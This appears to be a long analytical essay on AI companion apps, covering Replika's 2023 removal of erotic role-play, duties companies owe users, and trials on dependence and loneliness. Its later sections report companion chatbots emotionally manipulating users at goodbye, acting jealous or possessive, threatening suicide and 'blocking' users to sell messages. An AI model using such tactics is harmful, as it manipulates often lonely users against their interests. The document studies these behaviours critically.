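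Consumer law also offered the users little help. According to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, the law places few limits on a companion if the company discloses that it is artificial, doesn't put undue pressure on the user, and supplies a product that performs as promoted. Replika's customers could have argued that it failed the last condition, since they had paid for a romantic partner that no longer engaged in erotic role-play. A later US complaint about Replika concerned its marketing.

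### Measuring the reaction

Julian De Freitas, a Harvard researcher, and three co-authors treated the removal as a natural experiment, comparing users before and after a change the researchers hadn't caused. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, describes the results. On Reddit, the daily proportion of posts expressing fear, sadness, disgust or anger rose after the removal and stayed higher for nearly a month. In a survey the researchers ran shortly after the update, users who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

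The team published a larger version, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. It added a second case, the launch of GPT-5, when OpenAI removed access to the older GPT-4o. Across the two cases, the team analysed 54,861 posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 participants, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). After the updates, people wrote more negatively, spoke more of loss and more often wanted the old version back.

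*Identity Continuity* offers a possible explanation for why removing one feature could make a companion feel like somebody else. The theory is that people give some features more weight than others when they recognise an individual, depending on the relationship. A user who treats the AI as a colleague may barely notice a change in its endearments, while a lover may recognise it mostly by them. The paper cites research on the spouses of people with dementia, who felt less continuity in the marriage when communication became difficult or behaviour became challenging, but not significantly less with overall cognitive decline. The theory is about embodied AI such as household robots, and nobody has tested it directly on them or on Replika.

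De Freitas and his co-authors found in their survey that perceived identity change and mourning went together. That link alone can't establish which came first, because a user who is already distraught may be more inclined to say "that isn't him any more".

Hanson and Bolthouse (2024) studied what Reddit users wrote about the removal and found, in Lange's summary, that users treated erotic role-play as part of who their companion was and called its removal a "betrayal". People don't usually use that word when a software company drops a feature, and it implies that the company, or the companion, owed them something.

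Do and colleagues compared Replika's removal with 29 other changes that companies made to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026. They coded each change on four yes-or-no risk factors:

- whether it took away something the relationship depended on
- whether it directly affected a group known beforehand to be vulnerable, such as children
- whether the company failed to explain it properly in advance
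- whether the company offered no practical help, such as a refund, a copy of old conversations or access to the previous version

They rated Replika's removal of erotic role-play as high-risk on all of these except vulnerability. They made that exception because Luka's change applied to its users in general, and because they didn't want to infer vulnerability from the distress they were trying to explain.

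For 19 of the 30 changes, they then analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software flagged language associated with anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, grief and suicidal thoughts. To allow for general shifts in mood online, the researchers also tracked three forums that the changes didn't affect, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change, and grief language became more intense. Several reactions were worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on.

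These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary update. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access to a companion completely or drew a documented negative reaction from users. They wanted to exclude trivial updates, but this rule also excluded serious changes that users took calmly.

### What upset posts can show

The posts are good evidence that some adults were badly hurt soon after the update, and that many of them understood the change as losing someone. They can't establish what proportion of Replika's users felt this way. *Replika in the Metaverse* had warned before the removal that Reddit users couldn't be assumed to represent all users. Replika reported more than 30 million registered users in 2024, many of whom had presumably stopped using it or had never paid for romance. Someone who used Replika to practise small talk had no reason to write about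 the update, and someone relieved that it had stopped flirting might not have felt welcome to say so on a forum full of grief.

The share of negative posts may have risen because more people became distressed, or because the same distressed people posted more while contented users kept quiet. When moderators post links to suicide-prevention services and users discuss them, software that detects suicidal language may also count some of that discussion. The decline in negative posts after a month is just as hard to interpret. It seems to have begun before Luka restored the feature, so the restoration can't explain it, but users may have recovered or left the forum.

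None of this excuses the harm Luka caused. Even if only 2% of paying customers were grieving, the company still owed them something. The proportion matters more for decisions that affect everyone, such as whether a regulator should forbid changes of this kind.

### Refusal and withdrawal

Suppose two women open Replika on 1 March 2023, both wanting the erotic role-play that the company has removed. One has just downloaded the app, hoping to find a lover, and learns that it no longer offers this. The other has had a Replika husband for two years and has spent three weeks trying to get him to respond as he used to.

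The first woman is disappointed but no worse off than the day before. The second has arranged part of her life around the role. She may have told the companion things she has told nobody else, or stopped looking for a human partner. A refund can't reverse a choice like Valenciano's decision to leave her boyfriend. Unlike a company that turns someone away at the start, Luka had also invited this reliance by offering the role of partner, and had charged for it.

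Lange bases the difference on a principle from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Someone who deliberately leads another person to expect something, knowing that the person will rely on it, takes on obligations about that expectation even without a formal promise. The obligation should therefore grow with the reliance. A user who has had a companion for three years has a stronger claim than one who has had it for three days, but there is no exact day when ending the role changes from a late refusal to a withdrawal.

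In March, Luka likewise restored erotic role-play for people who had joined while it was on offer, but refused it to newcomers. The decision makes more sense as a response to existing users' reliance on the feature than as a judgment about whether erotic companions are good for adults. If that were the only question, treating identical requests differently would look arbitrary.

One objection compares Luka to a husband, who may stop wanting sex at any time, without notice. His wife has no right to insist, however long she has relied on him, and it would be strange if a user had a stronger claim on a chatbot. Lange answers that a person who changes their own side of a relationship has a stake in it and bears some of the loss. Luka had no such stake in any particular relationship, and changed an enormous number of them with a single update. The husband's freedom also protects his body and feelings,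 and Luka had no comparable interest at risk, though it may have had other good reasons to remove erotic role-play.

### The power to revise a relationship

Lange objects to companions that invite commitment while a company can rewrite them at will. He calls the company's ability "unilateral relationship revision power", and his objection closely fits this case.

He describes three results. The companion expresses commitment, but nobody in the conversation is bound by it. The user confides in the companion, but the company decides how that user is treated. And when the relationship goes wrong, nobody in it can apologise. Users who kept talking to their altered companions in February 2023 could complain to them, but the companions hadn't made the change. On this view, Luka used the same power in the users' favour in March and could use it against them the next month, so even the restoration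 wasn't a reconciliation.

People who understand this may start saving their conversations, comparing versions or looking for a replacement. Lange points out that such behaviour can look like unhealthy dependence even though it is a sensible response to an insecure arrangement. A company that cited this behaviour as a reason to withdraw the companion would be using people's fear of losing it to justify taking it away.

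#### Must the company keep the role going?

Lange says a company that offers an AI partner does not have to keep providing it for the rest of the user's life. A stricter rule would be hard to defend, because companies go bankrupt, regulators issue orders, and a feature may turn out to be dangerous. No prudent company would offer an AI partner if doing so committed it for the user's lifetime.

The Replika case does support a weaker duty. By restoring the old version for earlier customers, Luka showed that it could stop selling a role without ending it for those who already had it. When a company can do that safely and at reasonable cost, its decision to discontinue a role is a good reason to refuse new users, but it needs a further reason to cut off existing ones, such as evidence that the role is harming them. If the concern is minors, the company should try age checks first, because removing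 the role entirely also takes it away from every adult.

#### Must it give notice?

Giving notice is the best-supported duty. It places little burden on a company, and it lets people save what they want to keep, look for an alternative and say goodbye. Lange asks for advance warning of changes to a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, and help with moving elsewhere when a service closes. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss when warned that an immersive AI interaction was about to end than when it stopped suddenly. The warning helped most among people who were more strongly attached.

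Notice alone may not help much. The companion app Soulmate told users about a week before it shut down, and most of the 58 users Jaime Banks studied still found the loss complex and emotional, often describing it as a death. In their summary of the Reddit results, Do and colleagues link worse immediate reactions to a lack of practical help but don't mention a lack of notice. With 19 events and four overlapping risk factors, that omission is weak evidence that notice makes no difference. Some of the distress may also come when the company announces the change, before the change itself, which is what the researchers were measuring.

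Practical help is rare. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) write in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships. Do and colleagues found at least one useful measure in 8 of their 30 cases. For instance, when the company behind Moxie, a companion robot for children, ran out of money, it released software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working.

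An emergency can justify skipping notice. The Garante's order took effect on receipt, so Luka could hardly have given its Italian users a month's warning, but it was under no such order in other countries.

#### Should it have offered the role at all?

Lange's argument supports going further in this direction than he recommends. He extends his example of the financial adviser to a firm that treats its clients fairly, gives notice and honours every contract, but still encourages deep personal reliance on advisers it can replace at will. He thinks something about this arrangement is still objectionable. If he is right, a companion company could follow all his recommendations and still be doing something wrong. The only complete remedies would be to stop encouraging attachment or to give up the power to change companions at will. A companion that runs on the user's own computer, under the user's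 control, avoids the problem because no company can revise it.

Renting a home is a useful comparison. Tenants build their lives around the place and come to think of it as theirs, even though the landlord can end the lease. Most people accept renting but want notice periods, limits on eviction and the return of the deposit. The comparison is imperfect, since a landlord can't change a tenant's spouse the way a company can change a companion, but it suggests that adults can reasonably accept an insecure arrangement when rules limit what the stronger party may do. An adult who still wants a companion after being told plainly that it may change has a better claim to decide than Lange's argument seems to allow. Lange is right that a clause in the terms of service isn't a plain warning, especially if the companion says "I'll always be here for you" every night.

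The argument also makes refusing everyone the easiest way for a company to behave well, because it attaches duties to withdrawal but not to refusal. Lange extends a weaker form of his argument to general assistants. A maker that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion should either design it to disengage from such relationships when they emerge or accept the obligations that come with allowing them. A cautious maker will choose to disengage. But by the time a relationship has emerged, the user may already rely on it. An assistant that suddenly turns formal after four months of affection is doing on a small scale what Luka did in February 2023, so an assistant that isn't going to be someone's partner should tell them in the first week.

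## What trials show about dependence on AI companions

The grief of Replika's users in 2023 left little doubt that they had lost something they valued, but people can also miss things that are bad for them, such as cigarettes. To find out whether companions are good for their users, researchers have to compare people who use one with similar people who don't, preferably by deciding at random who gets one. Several teams have run trials of this kind, most lasting between a week and a month.

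### What the evidence would have to establish

Refusing a competent, well-informed adult for their own good would require evidence that people like them suffer serious harm that a milder measure couldn't prevent. Researchers have to measure that harm against what the adult would otherwise do, which may be to spend the evening alone.

A soft paternalist needs to show much less. Evidence that people misjudge how a companion will affect them, or that using one changes what they believe and want without their noticing, would justify a warning, a question or a short delay.

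The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" about AI risks in general, including risks to human autonomy. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is less acute for soft measures such as warnings, because an unnecessary warning takes a minute of an adult's time, whereas an unnecessary refusal denies them the relationship.

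### Measuring dependence

There is no standard test for emotional dependence on an AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored it from 1 to 5, using questions about distress at separation from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. The paper separately scored "problematic use", which it defined as excessive or compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life.

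In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured "separation distress" by asking people each week how sad they felt when their conversations with an AI ended. They also asked whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they acted on its advice. Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or leave.

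A high score on any of these measures does not amount to a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not demonstrate either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Even people who really do depend on an AI companion may not be harmed by it. People who rely on hearing aids would be distressed without them, and most people would be sad to say goodbye to a friend. Dependence is usually bad because of some further problem, such as neglecting other parts of life or being unable to stop when one wants to. The problematic-use score comes closer to measuring such problems than separation distress does, but neither measures whether the person would endorse the habit on reflection.

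### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, seven of them from the MIT Media Lab and four from OpenAI, asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The final sample was 981 people with an average age of about 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion app.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation. One version used text, one spoke in a neutral, professional way, and one spoke in a more expressive, emotionally engaging way. Some people could talk about anything, some received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily impersonal prompt, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

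The table gives the main differences at the end of the trial, adjusted for participants' starting scores and daily conversation time. A positive number means a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
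| Personal topics rather than open-ended | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences between the randomised groups were tiny in scale points. The loneliness scale ran from 1 to 4, and people's starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77, about 20 times the largest effect of voice or topic on loneliness. The biggest difference, the engaging voice's effect on dependence, was about a seventh of the standard deviation of dependence scores. Average dependence was also low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

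Even these numbers don't reflect random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for time spent talking, which the voice itself had changed. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjusted figure leaves out that part of the harm. When the researchers allowed the effect of time to differ between the versions, the advantages of voice faded among people who talked more.

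The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all conditions, loneliness fell slightly and people spent slightly less time socialising, but the researchers say holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can therefore help a company choose between a warm voice and a neutral one, but it can't show whether an adult is better off with ChatGPT or without it.

#### Heavy users

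The trial's best-known finding, shown in the table's last row, is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers didn't assign people to talk longer. Longer chats may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have chatted longer because they had nobody else to talk to. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who arrived lonely, but not for changes during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that left someone both lonelier and more talkative.

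"Heavy" use was also quite light. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Extending the trend to an adult who spends three hours every evening with an AI partner would be a guess.

The results for conversation topics do not fit easily with the idea that intimacy makes people dependent. People given personal prompts finished slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, but less dependent. Among people who talked longer, impersonal conversations were more strongly linked with dependence. The trial therefore gives little support for banning personal conversation to reduce dependence, though personal prompts, such as asking what someone is grateful for, are very different from romantic advances.

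### When wanting outlasts liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler who no longer enjoys slot machines and still can't stay away from them wants to play without liking it. That would be a good reason to doubt that the gambling is fully voluntary.

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same pattern with AI. They modified Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model, with a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to the model's internal activations whose strength they could vary. At the highest setting, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and signalled an interest in the relationship. At the lowest, it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use the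 model at one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. A third of these adults had already used AI for companionship or emotional support.

On average, liking and wanting diverged. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold models more engaging. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations rose, and was about 6 points higher overall with the relationship-seeking models. People also felt more understood by those models, but this feeling declined over the month.

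The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking fell. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so they may have been reacting to an ending rather than developing a craving. The extra rise with warmer models was about 0.6 points a week and only just reached statistical significance. In the goodbye test, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye after a month, and they were twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study after a single conversation. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies.

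Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by how their liking and wanting of the AI changed over time. For 45%, both rose together, and for 18% both fell. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. That 23% includes people who used any version of the model, even the cold ones, so it is not the share of people whom warm chatbots make dependent. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one additional person would fit the profile. Calculated from their odds ratio, about 25% of people using a relationship-seeking model would fit it, compared with about 21% of those using a cold one. The effect was larger when people had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, with one additional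 person for every 11.

After four weeks, the relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed UK politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to an AI only once. That comparison wasn't randomised either, but it suggests that the gap arose because the political conversations helped, not because the emotional ones did harm.

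After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were also more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious, but the result matters for informed choice. An adult who knows on the first day that their partner is software may be somewhat less sure a month later because of how the partner behaves. This is a good argument for repeating the facts during the relationship instead of stating them once at the start.

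The trial also supports changing a model's design before refusing to let it act as a companion. Attachment and the desire for future AI companionship were highest at a moderately warm setting rather than the warmest, and Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that setting. A company worried about dependence could make its model a little less warm. Participants came to like the cooler models more over the month, so users might not miss the extra warmth for long. Memory, which adults who want a lasting partner would probably ask for, made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

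### Relief from loneliness

The best evidence that companions help people comes from much shorter experiments. De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a human. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person, almost equal drops of about a quarter of a standard deviation each. YouTube had no significant effect, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 recruits, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held with those people included.

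In a second experiment, people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a chatbot with a memory, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell after each conversation. It also declined gradually over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to the chatbot, and the gap between the groups didn't widen. People got some relief each day and needed it again the next. This fits Sotala's comparison of loneliness with hunger, but it doesn't support his hope that the relief would gradually give people the confidence to meet others.

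People in the first experiment also underestimated how much the chatbot would reduce their loneliness. This suggests that some people are too pessimistic about AI companions, at least about the first 15 minutes, whereas soft paternalists tend to assume that people are too optimistic. A company that wants users to choose with accurate information should tell them this too.

SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a longer trial, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI companion, and the others wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students with human partners had briefly met them face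 to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations. New students are also surrounded by strangers who want friends. A housebound man of 80 can't easily be matched with one, so for him it may be more realistic to compare the chatbot with the journal.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends, but the researchers measured the size of the impact regardless of whether it was helpful or harmful.

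### Adults who chose a companion themselves

People in these trials used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Most of the evidence on people who sought one out comes from surveys. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

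Users who came mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users, and the difference was larger among those who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves. Intensive use in general went with higher well-being, so time spent with the app wasn't the problem by itself. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to come for companionship. Self-selection could therefore explain the difference, because if unhappy people seek out AI companions, users will be unhappier than average even if the companions help them. The researchers suggest this explanation and also the possibility that people develop a habit of turning to chatbots instead of each other.

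In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used the app at the start had no direct link with their well-being at the end. People who were still heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being, and less time with other people in person accounted for most of the difference. But the team measured in-person time only in the second survey, so the pattern would fit someone whose friends had moved away during the year as well as someone who had neglected them for a chatbot.

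The sample had also changed, because unhappier people were more likely to return for the second survey and intensive users were less likely to. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction can't fully replace the missing 743 people's answers.

Heavy use of AI companions and loneliness may each make the other worse. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article from an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and loneliness predicted heavier use. That possibility is a good reason to ask regular users how things are going. The finding is less useful for deciding about a particular adult, because it doesn't show whether this is happening to them.

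In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person, and the fall in loneliness lasted for at least two weeks after they went back to using AI. However, 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some of the benefit came from asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. If a hard paternalist treated a small rise in loneliness as enough reason to refuse an adult an AI companion, the same reasoning would justify refusing them help with a spreadsheet.

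### The people the trials left out

None of these trials assigned adults to a romantic AI partner, and apparently no trial published in 2026 did either. The surveys include few people with such partners. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, about 12 of the 331 people still using chatbots (3.6%) described them as romantic or intimate partners. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, but interviews can't establish what their lives would have been like without those relationships.

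Choosing a companion may also change what a person gets from it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had chosen an AI rated its support as better than a human's. A trial that gives chatbots to whoever signs up will therefore tend to understate the immediate value of a companion to an adult who asks for one. It could also understate the risk, because that adult may be lonelier than the average volunteer and will probably talk to the companion for much longer.

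Shi and colleagues also found that talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, whether they had originally wanted an AI or a human. A 28-day study with OpenAI had the same number of participants and kinds of conversation as the MIT trial. In it, daily chats shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. A changed preference isn't necessarily a worse one. But an adult who wants an AI partner for now and hopes to meet a human one later would want to know that the AI partner might make them want a human one less, and a chatbot could briefly tell them so.

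A trial's average could also easily hide harm to some users. Pang and colleagues hypothesize, based on 30 interviews, that the same AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, so that some people do better and others worse. If one user in 20 got worse by a full standard deviation, and each of the others improved by about a twentieth of one, the average effect would be zero. The user who got worse would have good reason to want protection, but the other 19 could reasonably object to a ban.

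The obvious remedy is to identify the people at risk in advance, but the trials have only begun to show who they are. In the MIT trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others finished lonelier, and people who had used companion apps before finished more dependent. Fang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. Unexpectedly, people who were already more dependent after the first week ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text, and with personal conversations than with open-ended ones. Making a chatbot colder when users show signs of dependence might therefore be the opposite of what they need.

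### Enough to warn, not enough to refuse

In November 2025, Stanford and Anthropic held a workshop for researchers, charities and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. *AI Companions* (2026), the resulting report by Hancock, Yang and colleagues, lists reduced loneliness and low-stakes social practice among the possible benefits, and dependency, isolation and manipulation among the risks. It concludes that the net effect is still an open empirical question. Participants disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, how much intimacy a companion should foster, and where protection becomes paternalism. Several worked for companies with a commercial interest in the answers, but the trials give no reason to think that people without that interest would have agreed.

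The results on fading appeal, changing beliefs and shifting preferences support soft paternalism, because they concern things a user may not foresee or notice. They would justify telling an adult at the start that the novelty tends to wear off faster than the attachment, and asking a few months later whether they still want the arrangement. The correlation with heavy use can also justify asking a question, since asking does little harm if the heavy user turns out to be fine.

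The evidence falls well short of justifying hard paternalism. In the UK trial, the clearest harm to well-being from random assignment was a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between people who discussed their feelings and people who discussed politics. That is far too small to justify overriding anyone's choice, whether or not a milder measure would work. The trials haven't established that AI partners are safe either, because four weeks of ten-minute conversations can't rule out harm over five years.

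A better test would recruit adults who already want an AI partner and ask a randomly chosen half to wait, as researchers sometimes do with people seeking therapy. Everyone in both groups would have made the same choice, so self-selection couldn't explain a difference between them. The researchers would need to follow participants for a year or more, report the worst outcomes as well as the average, and ask participants whether they were glad they had started. Some of those asked to wait would download a companion app anyway, which would make the results harder to interpret.

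## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

In most of the trials on dependence, people talked to a chatbot that researchers had set up. Companion apps, by contrast, make money from subscriptions, extra features and advertising, so their owners usually gain from longer conversations. If an app pressures users to stay, the hours they spend with it are weaker evidence of what they want.

### What the apps reply to a goodbye

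People can close a companion app without a word, but some say goodbye first, which gives the app a chance to respond before they leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in about 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer AI companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

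The researchers tested how six widely used apps respond to a user saying goodbye, running 200 conversations with each. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the user's side of four exchanges, then sent a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, did so.

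Real users may get such replies more or less often than this, because each test conversation started from scratch and a companion that has talked to someone for two years may respond differently. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, so some clingy replies may come from how a user wrote the character rather than from a company's policy. The study did not establish whether the companies intended any of the tactics. Its categories are also broad enough to include ordinary remarks. For example, "You're leaving already?" counts as the most common tactic, suggesting that the user is leaving too soon.

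### How long people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 US adults to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. They then told each person to say goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies using this tactic | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
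|---|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | None | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint of something more ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

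The paper's best-known figure, that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14x", refers to the rise from 0.2 messages to 3.6. The same tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. That matters little on one evening. The extra time could add up if this happened every night, but people might also learn to ignore the tactic. The experiment tried each reply only once, so it didn't test either possibility.

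A bigger weakness is that the researchers told people when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave, though many apparently did. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. More than 40% of these people answered politely. One tried to reassure the chatbot after it said it was afraid of being alone again.

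Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking, and anger helped explain the extra messages they sent after the other tactics, such as "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment and guilt explained neither. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't require an established bond.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated the imaginary company behind it. Replies that used restraint or neediness made them much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint did not, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Customers might therefore stop using an app over its crudest tactics but tolerate the most effective one.

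### What sixteen young adults heard

The evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

The AI companions often asked for reassurance. When one man said he was tired of studying, his AI partner asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. A third participant told her AI partner about her human boyfriend, and it responded jealously, so she began calling him "my boy best friend" instead. When she visited him, the app sent notifications asking why she was with someone else.

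Some companions went further. One woman's companion kept turning conversations towards sex after she had objected. Another woman wanted to break up with a character that had become possessive, and it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She hadn't knowingly chosen a possessive partner, because another user had based the character on a book she didn't know. A third woman's AI boyfriend would "block" her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

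Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns", designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. The paid arguments fit this definition well. But the researchers also count the follow-up questions that ended nearly every message, and a chatbot may ask those only because it imitates an attentive listener. They studied what the AIs wrote and what users remembered, which can't show what the designers intended.

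Six of the 16 people, including the man who was tired of studying, used general assistants such as ChatGPT. A product can evidently behave like a needy partner even if nobody marketed it as a partner.

### How the relationships grew and ended

Pressure was only part of these people's experience. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) uses the same interviews to describe how the relationships began and what people got from them. Many people started when they were lonely, stressed by exams or unhappy with a human partner. Others wanted to explore a fantasy or had seen an AI partner on TikTok. The relationships deepened because the AI was always available and people could confide in it without feeling like a burden. Some began talking to it from morning until they fell asleep.

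Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them overall. One woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more reliably because her companion encouraged her to. An autistic man used his to calm down between therapy sessions. Another woman treated hers as a "trial run" and said its pep talks gave her the confidence to make friends at college. One man stopped both his medication and his therapy after his AI partner helped him manage stress. He considered this an improvement, but his account doesn't show whether stopping was safe.

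Others described losses. One woman skipped classes to chat, and another became less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Four of the 16 wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death.

Seven people broke up with their AI, and five of them later went back. Most of the reasons they gave were about loneliness, so their return doesn't prove that the products kept them from leaving. One woman said that being apart from her companion felt like "taking drugs" because she had nobody to share good things with. One man returned after about a year because he was lonely. People also go back to former human partners for similar reasons. Several relationships faded when people no longer needed them, after an exam or after recovering from a breakup.

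The researchers found some participants through online communities and contacted others who had posted publicly about their relationships, so the sample was unlikely to include someone who tried an AI partner for a week and got bored. The interviews show that threats, jealousy and paid arguments happen, but not how often they happen or whether they cause lasting harm.

### How a needy design might cause harm

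*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes causes and effects for traits such as "high attachment anxiety", which in a companion means neediness, jealousy and distress when the user is away. The trait may arise because a company trains or selects its model for engagement, because the training data contains many jealous lovers, or because designers want a partner whose emotions seem believable. When the companion acts jealous, its user may see friends less often to avoid upsetting it. The user then has less control over their time, and their human relationships suffer.

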